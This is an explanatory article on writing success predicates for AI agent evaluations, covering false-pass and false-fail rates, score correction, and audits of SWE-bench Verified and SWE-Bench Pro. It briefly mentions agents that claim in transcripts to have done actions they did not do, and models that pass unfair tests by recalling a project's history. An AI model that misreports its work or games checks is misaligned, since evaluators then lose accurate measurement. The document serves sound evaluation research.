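# Writing success predicates for agent evaluations

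## What a success predicate is and how its errors change a score

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, then calls tools such as a command line or a booking system and reads the results, repeating this until it stops. To measure how good an agent is, developers give it a set of problems and count how many it solves. A person can judge ten attempts by reading them, but ten thousand are too many to read, so developers use a program instead. This program, called a success predicate, takes a finished attempt and returns pass or fail.

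Success rates on agent benchmarks (shared problem sets on which laboratories compare their models) are calculated from the verdicts of success predicates. Some developers also use the verdicts to choose what the next model trains on. Yin, Chen and colleagues point out in *VerifierBench* (2026) that a faulty predicate can then repeatedly reward the same violation or discard the same valid solution. Other names for a success predicate in the literature include verifier, reward function and test oracle.

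### Task, run, transcript, outcome

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a flight. The task consists of the request, the booking system in its starting state, and the success predicate. A run is one attempt by the agent, and the transcript is the record of every message, tool call and result in that run. The outcome is the state of the files, database or answer when the run ends. The agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The flight example and most of these terms come from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which calls a run a "trial".

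The predicate for this task ignores the closing message and checks the database for a reservation for this customer on this flight and date. An agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so the transcript is the easiest evidence to fake. In *Veritas*, a system that writes predicates automatically, the database therefore takes precedence over the transcript wherever both bear on a requirement. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) added this rule after some of the system's predicates accepted runs whose dialogue contradicted the database.

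Some requirements can't be checked from the final state. If company policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation before a refund, only the transcript shows whether it asked. The predicate also has to define when a state counts as final. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on web page controls, checks only what the agent has committed, so an agent that picks the right value but never presses Save fails if the page requires saving.

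### Graders and how they combine

A predicate contains one or more graders, which are programs or models that each score part of a run. Three kinds of grader do most of the scoring.

Test suites and state checks are code that examines the outcome directly. A test suite runs against the program the agent wrote, and a state check compares database records with the expected ones. In Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, a task is a folder with an instruction, an environment and a test script that writes a number to a reward file.

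A schema match suits structured output, such as the fields an agent has extracted from an invoice. It checks that the output has the declared fields and types, and compares the values with the expected ones. The comparison can differ by field. In an example from OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for tools the company is retiring, an email address must match exactly, while a name may contain a small misspelling.

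A judge model with a rubric can grade work that has no single right answer, such as a report. The rubric is a written list of criteria, and the judge is a second language model that checks the run against each one. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible and using a judge model otherwise. It also recommends letting the judge decline to decide when it lacks the information, for example by answering "Unknown".

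An evaluation with several graders needs a rule for combining their results into one verdict. The strictest rule is that the agent must pass every check. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for simulated office workdays. In one run, the strongest agent tested, playing a television programming director, rebuilt a disrupted schedule and told everyone who needed to know. It passed 11 of 12 checks but failed the day because it had offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager agreed.

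A weighted threshold adds up the scores and requires the total to reach some level. The same run would pass with a threshold of 90%. Whether it should pass depends on how much the missing twelfth matters, and here the offer had already reached the customer. Weighting can also let a record pass despite an important failure. OpenAI's example averages the name and email scores, so a record with a perfect name and a wrong email address gets 0.5 and would pass a threshold of 0.5. A hybrid rule avoids this by making some graders compulsory and averaging the rest. For example, it could require the email to match and the other fields to average at least 0.8.

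Requiring every check to pass makes it more likely that correct work is rejected. If each of 12 checks independently rejects good work 1% of the time, about 11% of fully correct runs fail at least one. Graders can also fail to return a usable result. CoworkerBench leaves a run unscored if the judge cannot decide a check. OpenAI's Python grader gives 0 when its code crashes, so a bug in the grader gets the same score as a bad answer.

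### What errors do to a score

A false pass is a run that the predicate accepts even though the agent did not do the task, and a false fail is a run that it rejects even though the agent did. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call the absence of both errors outcome validity. The two errors usually don't cancel, even in a large benchmark, as a little algebra shows.

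Let p be the true success rate, the share of runs in which the agent really did the task. Let s be the share of correct runs that the predicate accepts, and f the share of wrong runs that it accepts. Correct runs make up p of the total and contribute s·p passes. Wrong runs make up 1 − p and contribute f·(1 − p). The observed pass rate q is the sum:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

A decent predicate might pass 90% of real successes (s = 0.9) and 10% of failures (f = 0.1). An agent with a true success rate of 20% would then score 0.18 + 0.08 = 26%, and an agent with a true rate of 80% would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. The weaker agent's score is too high and the stronger agent's is too low, so the measured gap between them is 48 points instead of 60.

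Rearranging gives q = f + (s − f)·p, a straight line that runs from f for an agent that never succeeds to s for one that always does. The observed difference between two agents is therefore the true difference multiplied by s − f, here 0.8. The observed rate equals the true rate only when p = f/(f + 1 − s), which is 50% in this example. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a more lenient judge model with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. With those values the two rates are equal at 75%, so the judge overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is lower than that.

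Yin and colleagues measured s and f for predicates written by language models. They had 19 models each write a predicate for each of 222 tasks, then tested the predicates on outputs whose correctness they knew. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed best in their common set-up, with predicates that accepted 67.4% of correct outputs and 5.4% of wrong ones. The table applies the formula to these rates. The outputs were constructed test cases, so the rates would differ on real runs.

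| Predicate | s | f | True 20% appears as | True 80% appears as | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.10 | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| Lenient judge (Lee and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 42% | 78% | 36 points |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra (Yin and colleagues) | 0.674 | 0.054 | 18% | 55% | 37 points |

The last two predicates compress the gap about equally but produce very different scores. A mediocre agent seems respectable under the lenient judge, and a very good agent seems mediocre under the strict predicate.

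Solving for p gives a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

The correction turns the observed 26% back into 20%. In a real case, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper were making the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. At those rates, the correction leaves an observed 20% at 20% but lowers an observed 5% to about 2%. When success is rare, even a small false-positive rate f can account for more than half of the apparent successes.

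To apply the correction, people have to estimate s and f by labeling a sample of runs by hand. Suppose they label 100 correct and 100 wrong runs, find s − f = 0.8 as in the worked example, and observe a pass rate of 50%. The interval that Lee and colleagues derive is then about 11 points wide, no matter how many more runs the predicate grades. Dividing by s − f also magnifies every error in the estimates, so the correction becomes useless as s approaches f.

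An overall agreement rate can't replace separate false-pass and false-fail rates. In CoworkerBench, the judge's verdict matched the consensus of two human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 runs, and all eight mismatches were false passes, so the published scores are, if anything, too high. The false-pass rate f is eight divided by the number of runs the reviewers failed, which can't be worked out from the agreement rate.

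The correction also works only if s and f are the same for every agent being compared. Suppose agent A truly succeeds 60% of the time and agent B 55%, but B's answers more often match the format the predicate checks for, so s is 0.8 for A and 0.95 for B. With f = 0.1 for both, A scores 52% and B 57%. B now ranks above A, and correcting both scores with a single s would not restore the true order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents such a reversal between two real models.

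### Reference solutions and known wrong outputs

To measure s and f, someone has to run the predicate on outputs whose correctness they know from another source, because reading the code is not enough. Chen (2026) observes in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that benchmark builders tend to treat the reward function as the definition of success, so they don't test it. Errors in the function then go unnoticed, because the builders rely on that same function to detect errors.

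A success predicate needs at least two checks. It must accept a reference solution, meaning one known to be correct, which proves that an agent can solve the task and that the predicate accepts at least one right answer. It must also reject a known wrong output, the simplest being the result of a run in which the agent does nothing. Neither check is enough alone, because a predicate that always passes would satisfy the first and one that always fails would satisfy the second.

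Always returning fail is a common fault. Yin and colleagues analysed records from nine models and found that between 88% and 96% of false fails came from predicates that rejected every output for their task. One such predicate, for a bank's customer service desk, failed all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless read-only query. The model that wrote it had used up its test executions and submitted the predicate before any correct solution had passed.

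Testing a predicate only on a reference solution and a do-nothing run can miss errors. The predicate might handle both correctly but reject every other valid solution, or accept sloppy work. Zhang and colleagues generate more test cases mechanically from a reference sequence of actions. They drop one step or shift one argument to a neighbouring value to get a near-miss that the predicate must reject, and add a harmless lookup to get a variant that it must accept.

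The official predicates for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service agents, were tested on do-nothing runs and near-misses. On 33 of the tasks, the predicate rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near-miss, so a test that used only the do-nothing run would have missed the error. On average, the predicates for these 33 tasks rejected only 53% of near-misses.

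The reason a wrong output fails also matters. If a predicate rejects it because a file would not load, the rejection does not show that the check being tested works. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) therefore requires each of its 147 wrong solutions to fail on exactly the point it targets. CoworkerBench includes 690 deliberate wrong paths through its tasks, and 92.8% of its checks catch at least one of them. Nobody has shown that the other 7% or so can catch an error.

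The labels on these outputs have to come from the task, or the test is circular. For *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work in professional software, the task authors labelled alternative and defective solutions before the predicate ran, and a second annotator reviewed the labels without seeing the predicate's output. If they had labelled the solutions afterwards, an unexpected pass could have led them to label a defective solution as acceptable.

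Even a thorough set of known answers covers only the outputs that somebody thought of. Agents regularly find approaches that nobody anticipated, so Anthropic advises developers to read transcripts and revise the grading when it rejects valid work. This advice is in tension with the same guide's warning against delaying evaluations so long that developers end up "reverse-engineering success criteria from a live system".

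*GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents inside a networked game engine, revised its tests after a review of failures from preliminary runs. Some tests had rejected valid implementations, and one reference solution needed editing. *GameEngineBench* then froze the tests and reran every agent on every task.

The fresh runs matter because of the condition that s and f be equal across agents. If an author reads one agent's failures and loosens the predicate to accept its valid solutions, s rises for that agent. It does not rise for another agent whose equally valid solutions look different and have not been read. But if the author had not read the failures, the false fails would have remained. How does seeing the outputs first affect the predicate an author writes, and is a predicate written without seeing them any better?

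## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: tests that reject correct code

The success predicates in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, are tests that programmers wrote for their own projects, often years before any agent attempted the tasks. The programmers saw none of the outputs the tests would grade, so nobody could have adjusted the tests to favour a particular agent. The tests still reject a good deal of correct code, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning a version called SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. In July, OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended.

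### From a bug report to a verdict

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. When someone finds a bug or wants a new feature, they describe it in a post called an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the project's files, and the maintainers merge it if they approve. Many pull requests also add tests, short programs that run the new code and check the results.

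To build *SWE-bench* (2023), researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix. It edits the files, and its edits make up a patch. It never sees the tests, which are of two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they should show whether the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, pass both before and after the human fix, so they should show whether the agent broke anything else. The whole predicate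 fits in a few lines:

```
function passes(patch, task):
    repo = fresh copy of the repository from before the human fix
    apply patch to repo
    copy the hidden test files into repo
    for each test in task.fail_to_pass and task.pass_to_pass:
        if test does not pass:
            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

Every task built this way passes the two basic checks on a predicate, because the tests accept the reference solution (the human fix) and at least one of them rejects the untouched repository. But the construction process doesn't check whether the tests would accept a different correct solution.

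### Tests written for one change

A programmer who writes tests for a pull request has one solution in mind. The tests can call that solution's functions by name or compare its error messages word for word, and the maintainers don't mind because they are reading the same pull request. The agent has only the issue, which was usually written before the solution existed.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an extreme example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. An agent might reasonably make the function obey the setting. The maintainers instead decided to phase the setting out, and the hidden test passes only if the function warns users about this in the exact words used in the pull request. The maintainers settled on those words in a discussion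 the agent can't see.

A good test from the same benchmark concerns SymPy, a mathematics library. According to the issue, the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test calls `kernS` on that expression and checks the result, so any working fix passes, however the programmer wrote it.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a severe rating from any one of them removed it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for a vague issue description and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Overall, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

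The tasks that passed this strict filter looked fairly safe. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of them were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading entries could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid, counting doubtful cases as invalid to get an upper bound.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. Another team then checked every problem the engineers reported.

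One of the faulty tasks, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Programmers can annotate a variable with its type, as in `a: str`. A user reported that pyreverse ignored these annotations and wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. The human fix put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file begins by importing that function. An agent can make pyreverse draw the right diagram without creating a function of that name. If it does, Python stops with an import error before running any of the file's tests, so the predicate returns fail without checking the diagram.

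The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the agent is asked to fix. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function finds numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a exactly, then x = 0 is a solution, and the issue reported that the function missed it. The pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives only the issue about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

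The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task description didn't mention, as in the SymPy task. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, a total of 82, or 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the sample by model failure, which unfair tests can cause. The 16.4% is a minimum, since nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. Their tests are probably fairer, because they accept what o3 usually writes, but they might still reject another agent's equally good solution. This minimum is well above 10%, the top of the range Brand and Denain had given.

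If all 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. Some models passed such tasks anyway because the answers were in their training data. In django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and then implemented it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

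An unfair test can therefore favour a model that has memorised the project's later history over one that solves the problem in its own way. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how unstated names affect results on SWE-Milestone, another benchmark that grades agents with a project's own tests. Units of code whose tests depended on an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. The affected units might also have been harder in other ways, so Ding removed one unstated name from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled.

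Removing the affected tests changed some scores but left the ranking of agents on SWE-Milestone essentially unchanged. So unfair tests can make scores too low without changing which agent comes first, although they might change the ranking on another benchmark.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its requirements lists

OpenAI's February report recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent this kind of false fail. They kept the projects' tests but gave the agent more information. Besides the problem statement, each task has a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, a description of the interface (the names and parameters of the functions and classes that the tests call). For example, if a test checks for an exact error message, a requirement should give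 that message.

Without the extra text, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. That probably explains a large part of it, but the requirements also tell the agent what to build, so some of the additional failures may have been incorrect code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that solving an issue as a user wrote it is a different task from solving it from an expanded specification. It recommends that benchmarks report the source and date of added requirements.

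*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. It found that many requirements lists gave far more detail about the reference solution than the tests check. In one task, from the project flipt, code must give a wrong answer to pass. Flipt's programmers had added an operator to check that a value is not in a list, but mistakenly made it behave like the operator that checks that a value is in the list. Given the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, the new operator should return "true", but the test passes only if it returns "false".

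The flipt programmers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the earlier version. The reference solution passes because it contains the same error as the test. Running the predicate on a reference solution can't reveal an error that the solution and the tests share.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the 286 followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted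 its recommendation.

The engineers first judged each task from the prompt, the tests and the reference patch. They used the filter's analysis or the transcripts of the agents' runs only afterwards, so neither could sway that first judgement. But they saw only flagged tasks. Including some unflagged ones would have shown how often the same engineers call an ordinary task broken, and how many broken tasks the filter had missed.

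A broken task is not always one that rejects correct code. OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the prompt does not specify. OpenAI had called these "narrow" tests in February.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. OpenAI had called this problem "wide" tests.
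- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject.

The best score on the public tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound even by the agent-assisted count, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have passed some because their tests had low coverage, and others because it remembered or guessed the names they required.

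Renaming "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts" moves the blame from the test to the prompt. Either description fits sympy-18199. A benchmark author could make the task fair by deleting the tests for the two unmentioned issues or by adding those issues to the prompt.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's verdicts task by task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings from both audits but not the label for each task. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes manual review results and a list of the hidden requirements that the tests assume.

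### The repair by the benchmark's makers

Scale AI and Reflection AI replied in October 2026 with a revised benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which left 642. These changes affected about two thirds of the original tasks, although many of the repairs were to the grading software and not the tests or prompts.

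In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required behaviour, names or files the instruction never stated. In another 15, the instruction contradicted the tests. Together these tasks make up 21% of the benchmark. Most repairs for unstated requirements added a short detail to the instruction, such as an exact value or a function's parameters.

Twenty-three contracted engineers reviewed the suspected faults. Their rule was that the instruction must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. They discarded a task when a test depended on incidental details of the reference patch, because stating the requirement would have given the solution away. They also refused to edit a test to match an instruction, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures.

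A task from the vuls project shows how small the missing information can be. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name can't be read, the test requires a name based on its folder, so that `Sample.app` becomes `Sample`. The original instruction was to keep names unchanged except for trimming surrounding spaces, so agents reported `Sample.app` and none passed. After the engineers added a sentence saying that the name should lose its `.app` ending, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

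To check a repaired instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. The original construction of SWE-bench lacked a second correct solution written without knowledge of the first. One additional solution per task shows that the instruction is sufficient, but not that the tests accept every valid approach.

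Some correct patches failed for reasons unrelated to what the tests check. In a flipt task about configuration settings, every correct patch had to update a sample configuration file, and the hidden tests changed the same file. The old grading software couldn't combine the two sets of changes and returned fail before running any tests. Conflicts of this kind caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. The new software restores the file first, and the unchanged patch passes. In 16 other tasks, the list of required tests named a whole file instead of individual tests, so an unrelated or unreliable test in that file could make a correct patch fail. Dan and colleagues discarded these tasks.

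They looked for faults in the prompts and tests in two ways. First, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch, without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. Second, four agent set-ups attempted every task, and a judge model studied each failure to decide whether the agent or the task caused it. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first method had missed. Some faults became visible only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it. This is good evidence for reading outputs before trusting a predicate, although rereading only the failures introduces its own bias.

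Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the repaired tasks, or all but four. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because the models, the tasks and the grading software have all changed. But it does show that an agent with information about what the tests will check can solve almost all of the remaining tasks.

### Rules for writing fair tests

These cases suggest three rules for anyone writing a test-suite predicate. They can be followed before any agent has attempted the task.

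A test should check behaviour by running the program as a user would and looking at the result. For pylint-4551, it could run pyreverse on the small class the user posted and check that the diagram shows a type next to `a`. The user asked for "something like" `a : String`, so a test that requires this exact text would wrongly reject a diagram that shows `a : str`.

**The prompt should name every interface the tests require.** Sometimes a test has to call a new function directly because the function is what the user asked for. The prompt should then give the function's name, its parameters and the file it belongs in. It should also specify any exact messages and output formats the tests check. An agent can't deduce that a function must be called `get_annotation`, so a test that depends on the name measures luck or memory unless the prompt supplies it.

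Tests should check only what the prompt asks for. Pull requests often bundle several changes, so the task writer has to match each test to something in the prompt. This is difficult when the prompt implies a requirement without stating it. Brand and Denain describe an issue about a failure with negative hours, where the tests also covered negative minutes. They counted the task as invalid under their strict standard, but many programmers would expect a careful fix to handle both.

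OpenAI's second audit allowed tests to check requirements that an agent could reasonably infer, including from nearby code and the project's conventions. That seems a better standard than requiring the prompt to spell everything out, because real users leave a lot unsaid and a useful agent has to cope with this. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark from the company behind the coding agent Devin, is partly meant to measure how well agents respect unstated constraints. Maintainers of open-source projects write its grading criteria specifically for the benchmark, and a solution that misses a compulsory criterion scores zero. The best model in its published comparison scores 45.5%. Such a benchmark can be fair if a competent developer could discover the constraints in the repository, but not if they are arbitrary choices made in a discussion the agent never sees.

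Tests can avoid false fails on a vague prompt by checking only behavior that is the same under every valid reading. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of several coding benchmarks, classified 29 of the 113 prompts in a benchmark called DeepSWE as underspecified. One of them, for a scrolling text display, allows two readings of how the display should start. The official tests check the starting state only with automatic scrolling on, where both readings give the same result, and every run in the audit passed. An additional test that *TestJack* generated accepted the reference solution but rejected all of those runs, even though the prompt allowed their behavior. An author would have to clarify the prompt before adding such a test.

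Tests can be made fairer without removing or weakening any. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

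## Stronger tests and maintainer review: wrong code that passes

A maintainer might reject a patch that passed every test because the code is wrong in a way the tests don't check. In that case the predicate has returned a false pass. But a maintainer might also reject working code because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. The pass is then correct, because the patch does resolve the issue.

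Every correct patch passes fair tests, but a wrong patch can pass them too, because tests run a program on only a few chosen inputs and the patch can go wrong on any of the others.

### A wrong patch for a small function

The astronomy library Astropy reads a file format in which the word `NO` marks a missing value. An issue asked for the format's keywords to work in any mix of upper and lower case. A much simplified version of the code looks like this:

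```python
def read_value(token):
    if token == "NO":
        return None          # missing value
    return float(token)
```

The reference patch changes the condition to `token.upper() == "NO"`. The tests try two spellings:

```python
assert read_value("NO") is None
assert read_value("no") is None
```

A patch with the condition `token == "NO" or token == "no"` passes both tests. It is still wrong, because `No` reaches `float` and the program crashes. One more line catches the mistake:

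```python
assert read_value("No") is None
```

An extra test can also do harm. Suppose someone runs the reference patch on the word with a space on each side, sees an error, and writes a test that requires this error. The table shows the results for three patches.

| Condition in the patch | `NO` and `no` | `No` | Spaces must cause an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `token.upper() == "NO"` (reference) | pass | pass | pass |
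| `token == "NO" or token == "no"` (wrong) | pass | fail | pass |
| `token.strip().upper() == "NO"` (correct) | pass | pass | fail |

The test about spaces rejects a correct patch and accepts the wrong one. The issue doesn't mention spaces, and the reference patch raises an error for them only by accident. Programmers call such a test overfitted to the reference patch.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that adding a test that every patch must pass can only shrink the set of accepted patches. So a new test can lower f, the share of wrong patches that pass, but it can also lower s, the share of correct patches that pass, and a method for strengthening tests has to be judged on both.

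### Running every test and comparing behaviour

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass and still break something that the project's other tests cover. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's test files on 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They excluded failures that concerned only coding style, and repeated the runs to rule out tests that fail at random. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One of them made Django write session data in an older format that Django's own decoding function couldn't read.

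Running these tests is an easy improvement, because developers have already written them. To find errors that none of them cover, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. It works in four steps:

1. Skip any patch that is identical to the reference apart from comments.
2. Run the developers' tests and record which functions call which. Choose up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code by the shortest route.
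3. For each function, show a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and ask for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. Request ten attempts and give the model two chances to repair broken tests.
4. Discard tests that exercise anything other than the chosen functions. Run the rest 20 times with each patch, and keep a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

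PatchDiff found a difference from the reference patch for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. In one SymPy task, the library wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The agent's patch removed the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so the library accepted both ordinary points and points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test tries to create an imaginary point and checks for an error, which only the reference patch raises.

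A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One undecided patch fixed a crash that occurred when users saved a figure from Matplotlib, a plotting library. With this patch, the reloaded figure no longer had its canvas (the object it is drawn on), whereas the reference patch kept the canvas available. The issue didn't specify which behaviour users needed.

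If we apply the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches and add 23 that failed the developers' tests but showed no difference in PatchDiff, the error rate is about 11%. This counts every undecided patch as correct, and counting them all as wrong would raise the rate to about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from vague issues, and writing more tests won't remove it.

### UTBoost: extra tests for tasks that agents have solved

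Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also compare agents' patches with the reference, but the model that writes their tests doesn't see the agents' patches. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository, and works out where new tests belong. It narrows the location from files to functions to lines.
2. The model writes tests for that location. Yu, Zhu and colleagues sampled 61 times per task, mostly with a lot of randomness, to get varied tests.
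3. The software runs the new tests on the reference patch and on the agents' patches that passed the original tests. It flags the task if the results differ.
4. Two of the researchers read the flagged tests and patches. They add the new tests if they agree that the original ones were inadequate.

In a task from seaborn, another plotting library, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The original test used data with missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one with a missing value only in x.

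UTBoost found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those 23 Lite tasks, 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests (28.4%) failed the new ones. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 (15.7%) did.

These percentages cover only the tasks already found to have weak tests. The share of all passing patches that stronger tests reject is much lower. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, reports that UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of 11,041 passing patches, or about 1%, from 30 newer entries to the Verified leaderboard.

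Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in SWE-bench's grading software, which reads test results from a log. When a log entry ran over two lines, the software could read a comment as the test's name. Correcting such errors exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the new tests did. The code that reads the results can therefore cause a false pass even when the tests are good.

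### Tests shaped by the patches they grade

The agents' patches influence which tests these methods produce. PatchDiff gives its model a particular patch and uses the model to find a test that separates the patch from the reference. UTBoost's model generates tests without seeing a patch, but the researchers add tests only for tasks where some collected patch behaved differently from the reference. UTBoost can't improve the tests for a task that no agent has solved, because there are no passing patches to compare. About 18% of the tasks in Verified were unsolved at the time.

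A later agent that makes a new kind of mistake can still pass. The strengthened benchmark is then stricter on agents whose errors researchers have already collected, so f differs between agents and their scores are no longer comparable. To avoid this, researchers can derive the new tests from wrong patches they create themselves rather than from the graded agents' patches.

Yu, Cao and colleagues take this approach in *SWE-ABS*. The first stage of their method writes tests for untested code:

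1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes more tests.
2. GPT-5 checks the new tests for details specific to the reference patch, such as exact error messages or an unnecessary ordering, and loosens them.
3. An analysis program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class.
4. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

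Running a line doesn't guarantee that a test will notice a wrong result. The second stage therefore tries to get wrong patches past the tests:

1. GPT-5 edits the reference patch to make a plausible but wrong patch that passes the original tests.
2. Three language-model judgements, combined by majority vote, remove edits that have nothing to do with the issue. They also label each remaining patch as equivalent to the reference or not. These labels matched human ones in 98 of 100 sampled cases.
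3. If a wrong patch passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 adds a test that rejects it. If an equivalent patch fails, GPT-5 loosens the tests responsible.

The wrong condition in the Astropy example comes from one of these deliberately bad patches. The real tests tried only `NO` and `no`, so the patch passed.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) and caught at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. GPT-5's initial tests caught patches on 190 tasks. Covering untested lines added 8 tasks, and using deliberately wrong patches added another 53.

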